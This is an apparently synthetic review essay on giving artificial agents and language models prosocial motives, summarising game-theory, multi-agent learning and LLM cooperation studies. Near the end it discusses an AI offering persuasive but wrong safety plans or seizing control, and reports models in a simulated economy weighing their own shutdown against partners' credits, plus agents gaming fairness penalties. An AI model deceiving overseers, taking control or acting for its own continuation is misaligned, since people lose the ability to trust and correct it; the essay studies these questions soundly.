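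Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains why many philosophers reject that last step. Suppose A and B have shown each other their dispositions, and B has then made its choice. A's disposition can no longer benefit A, and A would now do better with a defector's disposition, which would bring it 5 instead of 3 if B has cooperated. By Gauthier's own standard, A should adopt that disposition and defect. B can foresee this, so B would not have cooperated. A mechanism that A could not switch off would solve the problem, but it would force A to cooperate against A's own standard of rationality.

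Macintosh's solution is for A to change its preferences. If A comes to prefer cooperating with the right partners, it has no reason to defect later. Adopting the new preferences best satisfies A's old ones, and cooperating then best satisfies the new ones.

The preferences have to be chosen carefully. Macintosh considers two sets that the economist Amartya Sen proposed as moral. An agent with the first set wants to cooperate whatever its partner does. It can be exploited, so a selfish agent would have no reason to adopt those preferences. The second set turns the game into an assurance game. This works if the agents can see each other's moves. If the moves are secret, each agent cooperates only if it expects the other to, and knowing that they both have these preferences gives neither a reason to cooperate.

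Macintosh therefore makes the new preferences depend on the partner's preferences as well as its moves. The agent most wants to defect against known defectors and unconditional cooperators. After that, it wants mutual cooperation, and then to cooperate with those who have the same priorities. This is a good commitment but not a kind one, since the agent exploits those who cooperate unconditionally. In a population, that exploitation is useful because it stops unconditional cooperators from spreading and making it easier for defectors to invade, as they did in Cimpeanu and colleagues' simulations.

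Macintosh doesn't settle whether people can change their wants at will, or how getting 3 points satisfies a want that the agent has since given up. The first problem is smaller for an artificial agent, because its designer can write the new utility function before it meets other agents. The second disappears if the designer is the one who wanted the 3 points. But Macintosh assumes that the agents know each other's preferences, so his solution needs reliable recognition, as Frank's does.

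### Which inner rewards evolve in repeated play

Agents that meet the same partner many times can learn from its moves whether to trust it. Dridi and Akçay (2018, *Learning to Cooperate*) asked which inner rewards evolve under these conditions. In their model, cooperating lowers the agent's material payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount, b. Each agent inherits four inner rewards, one for each outcome of a round, and learns from these instead of from its material payoffs, which determine how many offspring it has.

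An agent repeats an action that brought a positive inner reward and avoids one that brought a negative reward. A pair can therefore settle on an outcome only if both agents find it rewarding. Dridi and Akçay first compared four types:

| Type | What it finds rewarding |
|---|---|
| Realistic | outcomes that bring it a material gain |
| Other-regarding | outcomes in which it cooperates, so that its partner gains |
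| Selfish | outcomes in which it defects |
| Manipulator | outcomes in which its partner cooperates |

Realistic agents can invade a selfish population because they learn to defect against selfish partners and can learn to cooperate with each other. Each of the other three types can invade a population of purely other-regarding agents. Other-regarding agents can persist only alongside realistic agents that cooperate with them more often than with one another.

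The researchers then let all four numbers evolve freely, in simulations where partners stayed together for 150 rounds. Most of the successful types found mutual cooperation rewarding and being exploited unpleasant. This conditional motive supports cooperation with a willing partner and lets the agent learn to defect against a selfish one. But the population still spent about 15 to 20 per cent of the time with selfish rewards, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. When partners stayed together for only 10 rounds, selfish rewards were the most common at every ratio, because the conditional agents did not have time to learn to defect and the selfish agents did not need to learn.

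In another version, the inner reward formula could include the partner's payoff, the product of the two payoffs and the gap between them. When the benefit of cooperation was high relative to its cost, agents evolved to value the product, so a gain to the partner was worth more to an agent that was doing well itself. The weight on the partner's payoff alone stayed negative on average. Mutual cooperation did not become more common, but mutual defection gave way to rounds in which one agent cooperated and the other defected, so evolving concern for the partner did not end exploitation.

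### Moral and selfish learners in one population

Evolution removes motives that earn too little, but designers may release agents with those motives anyway. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put together 16 learning agents with different, fixed motives. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw everyone's last move, chose a partner and played one round with it for a payoff of 4, 3, 1 or 0.

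One type of agent was selfish. Four had prosocial rewards: for the pair's total payoff, for equal payoffs, for any act of cooperation (which the researchers call kindness), or for keeping a norm, with a penalty of 5 for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate. Four more types had the opposite rewards. Each population contained eight agents of one type and one of each of the others.

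Prosocial agents generally earned fewer points than selfish and antisocial ones, and the norm-keepers earned the fewest. When norm-keepers were the majority, they almost always cooperated but tended to choose aggressive partners, which repeatedly defected on them. They tended to choose these partners because a norm-keeper loses reward only by defecting on a cooperator, and it is least likely to do that with a partner that never cooperates.

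Guilt need not leave an agent this exposed to exploitation. Tennant and colleagues' moral agents learned only from their moral reward, so being exploited did not lower the reward of those that kept the norm. Suppose the same penalty of 5 were subtracted from an agent's material payoff. With a cooperator, the agent would get 3 by cooperating and 4 − 5 = −1 by defecting. With a defector, it would get at most 1. It would then look for cooperative partners and stop cooperating with defectors. A moral motive that replaces an agent's interest in its own payoff exposes the agent to exploitation much more than one that is added to it.

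The selfish learner mostly defected, even among prosocial agents. When most agents valued the total payoff, about 70 per cent of the population ended up cooperating, but the selfish agent cooperated only about 10 per cent of the time. When most agents valued equality instead, the selfish agent cooperated in nearly 40 per cent of rounds. An agent that wants equal payoffs does best by matching its partner's move, so these agents probably responded somewhat like tit for tat. They were not especially cooperative themselves, because mutual defection gives payoffs as equal as mutual cooperation does.

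### Cooperative agents among selfish players

Adding agents that always cooperate may do little to change selfish players. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, simulated players in groups of five. Each could contribute 1 to a pool, which was multiplied by m and split equally. A player gets back m/5 of its own contribution (0.6 at m = 3), so contributing leaves it better off only if m is above 5.

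The researchers replaced some of each player's four partners with AI agents and let the players' strategies evolve under three policies. When a rule forced the AI agents to cooperate, the players were no more willing to contribute, because the return on a player's own contribution was still 0.6. When the players could set how often the AI agents around them cooperated, they made the agents cooperate but kept defecting themselves. Hintze and Adami compare this to a driver who could program other people's cars to give way, and so benefit while the others wait.

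Only the third policy changed the players' behaviour. Each AI agent copied the player whose turn it was, so a player who contributed could count on the AI agents to contribute too. If a share ρ of the four partners are such agents, a contribution of 1 brings 1 + 4ρ into the pool, and contributing pays when m(1 + 4ρ)/5 is above 1. For a group of k + 1 players, the threshold is

m > (k + 1)/(ρk + 1)

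The threshold falls from 5 to 2.5 when one of the four partners is an AI agent. Copying works like assortment, because it makes cooperators more likely to have cooperative partners. The AI agents do not need to care about anybody, but the result assumes that they can read a player's choice perfectly.

*Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), a university news report on the study, describes the AI agents as overriding natural human greed. However, the players were simulated. They were as selfish under the third policy as under the others, but contributing was now in their own interest.

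*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports a more hopeful result from an experiment with people. Participants faced a shared risk that they could avert by contributing enough between them. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when people delegated their decisions to artificial agents, though the effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents. These agents played in place of the participants, whereas the players under Hintze and Adami's second policy controlled the agents around them.

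## Whether the motives survive learning in larger environments

An agent with a concern weight of 0.5 cooperates in the 5, 3, 1, 0 game because the payoff table shows what both players get from each choice. Larger environments have no such table, so the agent has to learn by trial and error which long sequences of actions help others. It may fail to learn this even if its reward includes their payoffs.

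### The river-cleaning game

Researchers study this problem in sequential social dilemmas such as the river-cleaning game Clean Up, a standard example. As *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes it, agents move around a grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up in the river, and above a certain level they stop growing. An agent can remove waste with a beam, but the beam has a short range, so the agent must leave the orchard to use it. Cleaning earns no reward. Agents can also punish each other with a second beam, which subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the reward of the agent that fires it.

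In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained groups of five agents in this game. A group of selfish agents rarely cleaned and earned 248 in an episode of 1,000 moves. When each agent's reward also rose with the others' rewards, the group earned 1,530.

Even with an internal motive, cooperation is harder to learn here than in a two-by-two game. If the river is full of waste, one cleaning move produces no apples for anybody, so an agent may have to clean for some time by chance before its reward changes. Even then, the apples appear later, and other agents may eat them. Mohamed and colleagues' learners discount future rewards by 1 per cent per move, so an apple 100 moves away is worth 0.37 of an apple now, before any concern weight reduces its value further. The other agents' rewards also rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the cleaning, which makes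 the effect of cleaning harder to learn.

An experiment with two agents shows that agents can fail to learn the best joint behavior even when they have no conflict of interest. Each agent received the average of both agents' rewards, equivalent to a concern weight of 0.5, so both had the same objective. In all ten runs, one agent still did nearly all the cleaning while the other ate. These pairs earned about 180 per episode, compared with about 120 for selfish pairs and 310 for pairs with a motive that combined altruism and fairness.

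### The first motives in these games

In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learning agents Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion. Comparing rewards at a single moment would say little, because agents eat at different times, so each agent has a running score:

new score = decay × old score + latest reward

*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) uses settings that give a decay of about 0.89. An apple adds 1 to the agent's score when the agent eats it, and ten moves later it still counts for about 0.3. The penalty for inequality depends on these scores.

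Hughes and colleagues found that a dislike of being ahead kept agents cleaning in Clean Up. A dislike of being behind makes cooperation harder to start in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it helped in the apple-picking game Commons Harvest because it made agents punish those that took too many apples.

In 2020 Kevin McKee and colleagues gave agents social value orientations and studied how a mixture of orientations affects a population. In their version, each agent has a target angle and loses reward when the actual angle differs from it:

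angle = arctan(others' average score / own score)

A target of 45° means the agent wants its score to equal the others' average. If its score is 4 and the others average 1, the angle is 14° and the agent is 31° off target. Unlike the concern weight λ, the angle depends on the ratio of the scores, not their size, so an agent can move closer to its target by making others worse off.

McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022), in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, used the same kind of motive in a simpler game called Coins. Two players of different colours collect coins in a small room. A player gets 1 for every coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. If both players ignore colour, about half the coins they pick up are the other player's colour, so each coin brings the pair 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 on average.

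Selfish learners stayed close to that result throughout 50 million moves of training. They quickly learned to collect coins but never learned the cooperative rule of taking only their own. Agents with a target of 45° learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to leave the other player's coins alone, and their joint reward rose markedly. However, each agent trained against itself, so its training partner always had the same motive.

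McKee and colleagues then had 101 people play for money with the agents and with a clumsy version of each, made by replacing half its moves. People preferred both prosocial agents, even the clumsy one, to both selfish agents. They also preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one. Where people can choose their partners, this preference would give prosocial agents some of the assortment that protects them from selfish competitors.

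### Agents that earn different amounts

Inequity aversion and the 45° target both treat unequal rewards as a sign that someone has behaved selfishly. In February 2026 Demir and colleagues showed how this goes wrong when some agents can earn more than others. Suppose two suspects face a prisoner's dilemma, but B always serves five extra years because of an earlier conviction. If B testifies and A stays silent, A serves three years and B serves only the extra five. B has exploited A, but B's longer sentence makes B look like the victim.

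Their correction rescales each agent's running score so that its own lowest score so far is 0 and its highest is 1. In this example, A is at 0 and B is at 1, so B is clearly ahead.

The researchers tested this in a version of Harvest with ten agents, five of which earned 0.5 per apple and five 1.5. An agent could also zap another, which removed it from the game for 25 moves. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners lost so much reward for being behind that they stopped moving. With the 45° target, the low earners mainly zapped high earners. If a low earner has a score of 1 and the others average 3, it is 27° off target. Zapping them until their average falls to 1.5 would reduce this to 11° without any agent gaining apples.

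The corrected agents no longer singled out the high earners. In Coins, one agent earned three times as much per coin as the other. With the corrected form of inequity aversion, both learned to take only their own coins. The uncorrected form led to only some cooperation, and selfish learners ended with an average reward of zero.

These corrections remove the assumption that equally cooperative agents earn equal rewards. An agent also no longer needs to know everybody's rewards at all times. The agents it can see report their own current scores and pass on older estimates of the others' scores, though this relies on honest reports. The designers still chose how strong the motive should be for each type of agent. For inequity aversion in Coins, they multiplied its strength by 4 for the low earner and by 12 for the high earner. They tested the new scale and these multipliers together, so the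 results do not separate their effects.

### Altruism and fairness together

The motive that did best in the two-agent version of Clean Up comes from *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference*, which appeared online in July 2026 but carries a conference reference from 2022. Its utility for two agents is

utility = (s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *own* and *other* are the rewards the two agents go on to receive, s is the weight on the agent's own reward, and ρ sets how much the agent cares about equality. At ρ = 1 the formula is the familiar weighted average, with a concern weight of 1 − s. Lower values of ρ make unequal outcomes worth less. The researchers used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2 in Clean Up. The table shows what these values mean for a total of 200 apples.

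| Own apples | Partner's apples | Utility from concern alone (ρ = 1) | Utility with fairness (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 60 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 150 | 120 | 111 |
| 0 | 200 | 140 | 34 |

An agent this altruistic would most prefer its partner to have everything if concern were its only motive. Adding fairness makes it prefer that both have a reasonable share, though it still favours its partner.

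In a hard version of Clean Up, where the cleaning beam failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 runs with the combined motive and in 2 of 10 with inequity aversion. The difference was smaller in the normal version (6 runs against 3), perhaps because one agent could keep the river clean enough alone. In Harvest, pairs with the combined motive earned about 720 per episode, selfish pairs 490 and inequity-averse pairs 430, although this comparison used only one random starting point. The selfish pairs also had the most equal rewards, because both agents overharvested, so inequity aversion would have given them almost no reason to harvest less.

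A designer who uses this utility does not have to choose between altruism and fairness, or judge agents only by what they have already received. Each agent must still know the other's rewards. The researchers also found the two numbers by trying many combinations, and the best ρ was 0.2 in Clean Up but 0.6 in Harvest.

### Taking the strength of guilt from people

Designers could avoid such searches if they measured a motive's strength in people. Mehta and Shah (2026) tried this in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, using data from 40 people who had played a lottery game in a brain scanner. Players chose between a safe payment and a gamble, sometimes for a partner as well, and regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. A partner's bad result lowered a player's happiness by an estimated 1.118 points more when the player had made the choice than when the partner had. Mehta and Shah used this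 difference as the strength of guilt.

Their artificial agents played a similar lottery, which is much simpler than a sequential social dilemma. When a gamble pays the partner less than its average value, the agent that chose it receives a guilt penalty of 1.118 times the shortfall. Suppose a gamble pays each player either 30 or 10 with equal chances. The partner falls 10 short of the average of 20 half the time, so guilt lowers the gamble's value to the chooser by 5.59 on average. The agent therefore accepts any safe payment above 14.41, whereas a selfish agent would accept only one above 20.

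| Strength of guilt | How often the agents chose the safe payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People in the experiment | 48.4% |

The agents given the guilt strength measured in people came closest to human behaviour, but this is weak evidence that the measured value is the right one. That value comes from the happiness ratings, not the brain scans, although the paper calls the method neurally grounded. Its standard error is 7.39, so a conventional 95 per cent interval would run from about −13 to 16, which includes zero, or no guilt. Each result also comes from a single training run.

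The units are also a problem, because the estimate is in points of happiness but the agents multiply it by a shortfall in payoffs. If people had rated their happiness from 0 to 10, the same answers would have given a strength of 0.11, and the agents would presumably have behaved much more selfishly. The method estimates the strength from data instead of setting it by hand, but somebody still chose the scale that connects happiness to payoffs, and Mehta and Shah wrote the form of the guilt penalty themselves.

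### Caring about rewards that an agent cannot see

Most of these motives need other agents' rewards as an input, but companies that run competing agents have little reason to share them. In October 2026 Mohamed and colleagues replaced this input with an estimate. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next, then applies the same prediction to another agent's observations and actions. An agent that has learned that eating an apple brings a reward of 1 can recognise that another agent has received the same reward when it eats an apple.

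The researchers used the estimates to add the motive to the agent's reward. Alternatively, they left the reward unchanged and used the estimates to make the agent more likely to repeat actions after which the others did better than expected. The table shows the results for five agents in Clean Up, averaged over eight runs. "Benevolence" means valuing the average reward of the others.

| Motive | Information about others' rewards | Group's total reward | Poorest agent's reward |
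|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 248 | 5 |
| Benevolence | true rewards | 1,530 | 0 |
| Benevolence | estimates, used in the learning rule | 1,286 | 83 |
| Inequity aversion | true rewards | 964 | 96 |
| Inequity aversion | estimates and expected future rewards | 1,353 | 252 |

The most productive group in the table was also the least fair. Its two poorest agents did 96 per cent of the cleaning, while its richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. In the inequity-averse group that used estimates, the two poorest did 51 per cent of the cleaning, not far from the 40 per cent they would do under an equal split.

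Inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards, probably because of the look-ahead in the last row, which counts what another agent can expect to earn as well as what it has earned. On a running score alone, a cleaner seems to be behind just before its work is rewarded, so an agent that strongly dislikes being ahead stops eating. The look-ahead reduces this mistake. When Mohamed and colleagues removed it, the group's total in Clean Up fell by about half, which would put it below the result with true rewards.

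The look-ahead failed when each agent could see only the area around it. Inequity-averse agents that used it earned nothing in Clean Up, although their estimates of others' rewards were as accurate as before. Agents given the true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead. They had learned to value positions from their own limited views, and they misjudged what other agents could expect from different parts of the map. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the learning rule still earned about 1,280.

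Mohamed and colleagues' agents thus don't need to see one another's rewards. During training, however, they still see everything the others observe and do, and their estimates of the others' rewards are accurate only if the same events reward every agent equally. When two of the five agents valued apples twice as highly as the rest, the estimates were wrong, but the poorest inequity-averse agent still earned 224, compared with 117 when the agents saw the true rewards. The weights still had to be tuned, and the researchers compared 108 settings for the five-agent version of Clean Up alone.

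A motive can also make agents willing to help without making them take turns. In another of their games, Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever, losing 1 each, to open a door that lets the others leave and earn 10 each. The best possible total is 17. Selfish learners never opened the door reliably. Several groups of caring agents reached 17, but the same three agents in each group pulled the lever every time.

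Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of how every agent had done in earlier episodes, and reduced its reward from new gains if it had been ahead. In one group this spread the burden and gave even the poorest agent an average gain of 1.3, but the total fell to 13.1. Exactly three agents pulled the lever at the first attempt in only 18 per cent of episodes, the rate expected by chance if they chose independently.

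### A reward term is not yet a motive

In the two-by-two game, an agent that reasons from its utility weighs its partner's payoff whenever it chooses. But Mohamed and colleagues' agents used the formula for benevolence or inequity aversion only during training. Afterwards, each acted on what it observed, following habits that had earned reward in training. An agent that cleans the river may have learned that others need apples, or only that moving towards waste and firing a beam tends to earn reward. These studies trained and tested their agents in the same games, where an agent would behave much the same whichever it had learned.

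Some agents reduced a penalty for inequality in ways that helped nobody. Demir and colleagues' low earners zapped the high earners. In Mohamed and colleagues' tuning runs, agents that saw true rewards and strongly disliked being ahead harvested nothing in Clean Up, which left them equal. In Commons Harvest, inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended with an average group total of −1,935, which only repeated use of the punishing beam can explain. Better learning would not necessarily prevent such results, because a more capable agent can also find more ways to reduce the penalty.

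Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, discussed this problem in posts from 2025 and 2026. He traces much of human kindness to drives built into the brain's reward system. One makes us feel good when people we care about are happy and bad when they suffer, and another makes us enjoy other people's approval. He expects a highly capable reinforcement learner without such drives to pursue its goals ruthlessly, so he wants researchers to work out how the drives function in people and build something similar into AI.

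Nobody knows what code would produce these motives. A program that runs Clean Up can read an agent's reward from memory, but no such number exists for a stranger's happiness in the real world. A reward function would have to identify that happiness among concepts that the AI learns and keeps revising. The simulated agents avoided most of this problem. Yoshida and Man's agents expressed hunger in the same way as their partners, and Mohamed and colleagues' agents mostly earned reward from the same events as one another.

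A capable learner may find ways to satisfy a drive without helping people, even if the drive seems to refer to them. Byrnes gives the example of people asking an AI for a plan to keep even more powerful AI safe. If the AI's goal is for them to be pleased with the answer soon, an incorrect plan that convinces them serves that goal as well as a correct one. If its goal is for them to be pleased in the long run, it might do better by taking control and changing what pleases them.

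One critic replied that an AI might cooperate without caring about anyone if it disliked risk enough. Suppose its utility from an amount x of resources is 1 − e^(−x), which never exceeds 1. An 80 per cent chance of seizing unlimited resources, with a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing, then has an expected utility of 0.8. A guaranteed 2 units has a utility of 0.86, so the AI prefers the guarantee. People could therefore get its help by offering it a small amount of resources, whatever else it wanted.

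Byrnes objected that this works only while people control what the AI can get. If people have to approve its plans, the AI still gains by making the plans persuasive, and paying it afterward doesn't help if a bad plan causes a catastrophe. If they let it act unchecked, it can take what it wants at no risk. The critic agreed that this was a flaw, but still expected risk-averse AIs to keep the world safe if people trusted them to act alone. Byrnes answered that such an AI might well stop other dangerous AIs for its own sake, but what happened to people would then depend on whatever else it wanted.

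## Whether language-model agents cooperate from motives, and with whom

Researchers gave almost all the agents described so far their motives, either directly or through simulated evolution. A language model's dispositions towards other agents come from its training rather than from a utility function that someone wrote. Its developers train it to predict text that people have written, and then to follow instructions, solve problems and behave acceptably. Researchers have to infer the resulting dispositions from what the model does.

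A language model may cooperate out of concern, because it gives weight to its partner's results, or out of calculation, because it expects cooperation to benefit it later. It may also be imitating people. Its training text contains many stories in which people return favours and many discussions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the model may reproduce these patterns without weighing anybody's payoff. These explanations often predict the same move, so researchers need cases in which they predict different moves.

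### Free-riding in a public goods game

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared models that reason step by step before answering with models that answer directly. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups, and decided how many tokens to put into its group's pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent and the members split it equally. In one of the groups, members could then spend extra tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gave a rewarded agent 1 token or took 3 from a punished agent. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal.

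If all seven agents join the same group, an agent that contributes 1 token gets back 1.6/7, or 0.23, for a net loss of 0.77. The other six gain 1.37 between them. Without rewards or punishments, a selfish agent contributes nothing. To contribute solely out of concern for the others, an agent must value each of their tokens at more than 0.77/1.37, or 56 per cent, of its own.

| Model | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free riders (5 tokens or fewer) | Average payoff per round |
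|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models answer directly, and none of them free-rode. The reasoning models contributed less, but not all of them free-rode. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode. With more reasoning, its average contribution rose but its payoff fell, because its agents also punished more. Each punishment destroys four tokens in total, and at high effort the agents earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had by neither contributing nor punishing. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single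 run.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to classify the agents' explanations of their decisions. Agents in groups where cooperation grew used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups where it collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited equilibrium play (by 32 points), the benefits of free-riding (28 points) or a wish to keep things simple (27 points).

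Both kinds of agent may have been calculating their own payoffs. In an explanation that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues print, Llama gives an expected increase in its own payoff as one reason for contributing all 20 tokens. In a group of seven, the pool would return only 4.6 of those tokens to it. The explanation also mentions rewards Llama might receive, which could make up the difference, but its generosity may rest as much on poor arithmetic as on concern for others.

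### Newer models

Later models are better at the arithmetic, and how much they cooperate depends heavily on the situation. In CoopEval, where the prompts told models to maximise their own points, the newer models almost always defected unless they had a mechanism such as a contract. One of these models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, did not use step-by-step reasoning, so such reasoning alone cannot explain the defection.

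In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that newer reasoning models (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones. The models played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, presented as a choice between two investment projects. Their partners were scripted. Generous partners rewarded cooperation and overlooked some defections, while extortionate partners used a strategy like the ones Press and Dyson described.

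The last round separates calculation from the other explanations because the partner can no longer respond. Defecting against a cooperator in that round brings 7 instead of 5, with no later loss. GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of every match with generous partners, as a selfish agent with foresight would. Claude 4.6 cooperated in the last round of every match, so it can't have been choosing based on how its partner would respond. Gemini 3 always cooperated with partners that had a good reputation, but only sometimes with those that had a bad one.

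Claude's choice fits a conditional motive, such as guilt about defecting on a cooperator. It fits imitation equally well, since an agent that copies its partner's last move also cooperates to the end, and tit for tat appears in the model's printed explanation.

Another of De Melo and colleagues' tests, the "harmony game", bears on imitation. Each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so selfish and caring agents should both always cooperate. The older models in the study (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, and they often mentioned matching the partner's move when explaining their choices. Much of their behaviour therefore followed a social habit, regardless of the payoffs. The newer models cooperated every time.

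### Emotion with the payoffs held fixed

The same experiment tested whether a partner's emotions matter. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. A partner with "cooperative" emotions looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. A partner with "competitive" emotions reversed these expressions, and other partners kept a neutral face. The payoffs were the same throughout.

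The table shows how strongly each factor affected cooperation, measured by partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in cooperation, from 0 to 1, that a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

| Player | Partner's strategy | Partner's reputation | Partner's displayed emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 0.957 | 0.166 | 0.012 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.318 | 0.142 | 0.114 |
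| GPT-4o | 0.717 | 0.660 | 0.030 |
| Claude 4.6 | 0.954 | 0.385 | 0.009 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.863 | 0.238 | 0.039 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.685 | 0.248 | 0.011 |
| People, in an earlier experiment | 0.183 | 0.016 | 0.015 |

Emotion had a small effect on the older models. When they were analysed together with the human players, cooperation was 55 per cent with partners that showed cooperative emotions and 44 per cent with partners that showed competitive ones. Emotion had no significant effect on the newer models overall (0.003), and only Gemini 3 responded to it significantly. The faces still changed the newer models' predictions of what their partners would do (0.102). These models seem to have used a face as weak evidence about the partner and then relied on the partner's moves, which were better evidence.

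An emotion on a partner's face gives a model information, whereas guilt in the agents of earlier sections is an internal motive. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, came closer to creating such a motive by changing the models' internal workings. They had each model read short descriptions of events that make people angry, happy, sad, afraid, disgusted or surprised, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. From these they worked out a direction that distinguishes, say, anger from the other emotions. They then pushed the model's activations in that direction while it made a choice in a game. This technique, called activation steering, leaves the game's payoffs unchanged.

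They tested 23 small models, with between 270 million and 4 billion parameters, in scenarios built on games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the stag hunt. One measure gives the average size of the change in a model's choices, as a fraction of the largest possible change. The other counts a change as positive if it goes the way that studies of people predict and negative if it goes the opposite way. Here are three of the models, averaged over all the games, when they answered without step-by-step reasoning:

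| Model | Emotion: size of change | Emotion: change in the human direction | Random push: size of change | Random push: change in the human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.373 | 0.039 | 0.369 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.238 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.228 | 0.001 | 0.231 | −0.002 |

Steering changed choices a great deal even though the payoffs stayed fixed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-0.5B's average change was 0.449, meaning that it switched between the two actions nearly half the time. But steering in a random direction changed choices just as much, so most of the effect came from disturbing the model in any direction. The emotional content explains at most the small tendency to shift choices as humans do, which Llama-3.2-3B had and Gemma-3-4B lacked.

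It is also unclear how well the steering produced the intended emotions. Lin and colleagues tested this by steering one layer of a model at a time and asking the model to name its emotion. At a strength of 1, the intended emotion became the most likely answer for 20 of 88 layers with anger, 3 with happiness and none with the other four emotions. In the games they steered a third of the layers at once, at strengths from 0.6 to 1.5, so the effect there may have been stronger.

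In 18 of the 23 models, choices changed more when the model reasoned step by step first, perhaps because an early disturbance could build up over the longer text. A designer who hoped to add guilt or empathy to a small model this way would change its choices greatly, but mostly unpredictably.

### Separating concern from calculation

A selfish agent with enough foresight can behave exactly like an altruist, so counting cooperative moves will not reveal a model's motive. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) propose experiments that change one factor at a time to test which explanation predicts the model's response. They divide a model's utility into its own benefits, including any that cooperation brings later, and the partner's utility, valued for its own sake.

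| What the researcher changes | Example | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| whether cooperating can pay off later | tell the model that future partners will see its choices | if behaviour changes, the model calculates |
| what the partner receives | tasks the partner prefers, in place of money | if the model gives in a single encounter, this suggests concern, because the partner cannot use the gift to repay it |
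| how the partner is related to the model, with its usefulness unchanged | call an identical copy a "fork" or a "continuation" | if behaviour changes, concern plays a part; if not, nothing follows |
| how useful the partner is likely to be | say that it has similar goals, or that it spends its spare money on video games | if behaviour stays the same, this counts against calculation; if it changes, either motive could be the reason |

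Each interpretation depends on an assumption. The comparison of names, for example, assumes that the model predicts the same behavior from the copy whether it is called a "fork" or a "continuation". Perrault and Wilder therefore recommend combining several designs, since they are unlikely to all fail in the same way.

The designs were tested in a simulated economy where models earn credits by completing tasks. Every model pays 10 credits per round in upkeep, and the environment permanently shuts down any model whose balance falls below zero. In one choice, a model with 9 credits could take 1 credit, just enough to keep itself running, or let another model receive 100 credits and be shut down itself.

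GPT-5.6 Sol valued its partner's credits as highly as its own (a concern weight of 0.5) if the prompt described the partner as its continuation, as a fork of it, or as having similar goals. It valued other partners' credits less. It often accepted its own shutdown to give a continuation 10,000 extra credits but almost never did so for a fork, although the prompts described the two copies in otherwise identical words. When its choices were public, it gave its partners more credits and more preferred tasks. Perrault and Wilder conclude that it is concerned for partners it treats as close to itself and calculating towards the rest.

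The willingness to be shut down could also be selfish. A model that takes "continuation" to mean its own future may be saving credits for itself, as a person saves for old age. The experiment shows that the word matters, but a selfish agent with a broad idea of what counts as itself would respond to it too.

GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol, but it also tended to keep any partner running, whether or not its choices were public. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, valued nearly every partner's credits as highly as its own, gave up tasks it preferred, and let itself be shut down to keep a partner running. Making its choices public changed little. This is the best evidence here for something like concern, because Fable kept giving whether the selfish reasons to do so became weaker or stronger. Fable was less protective of a partner that spent its spare credits on video games.

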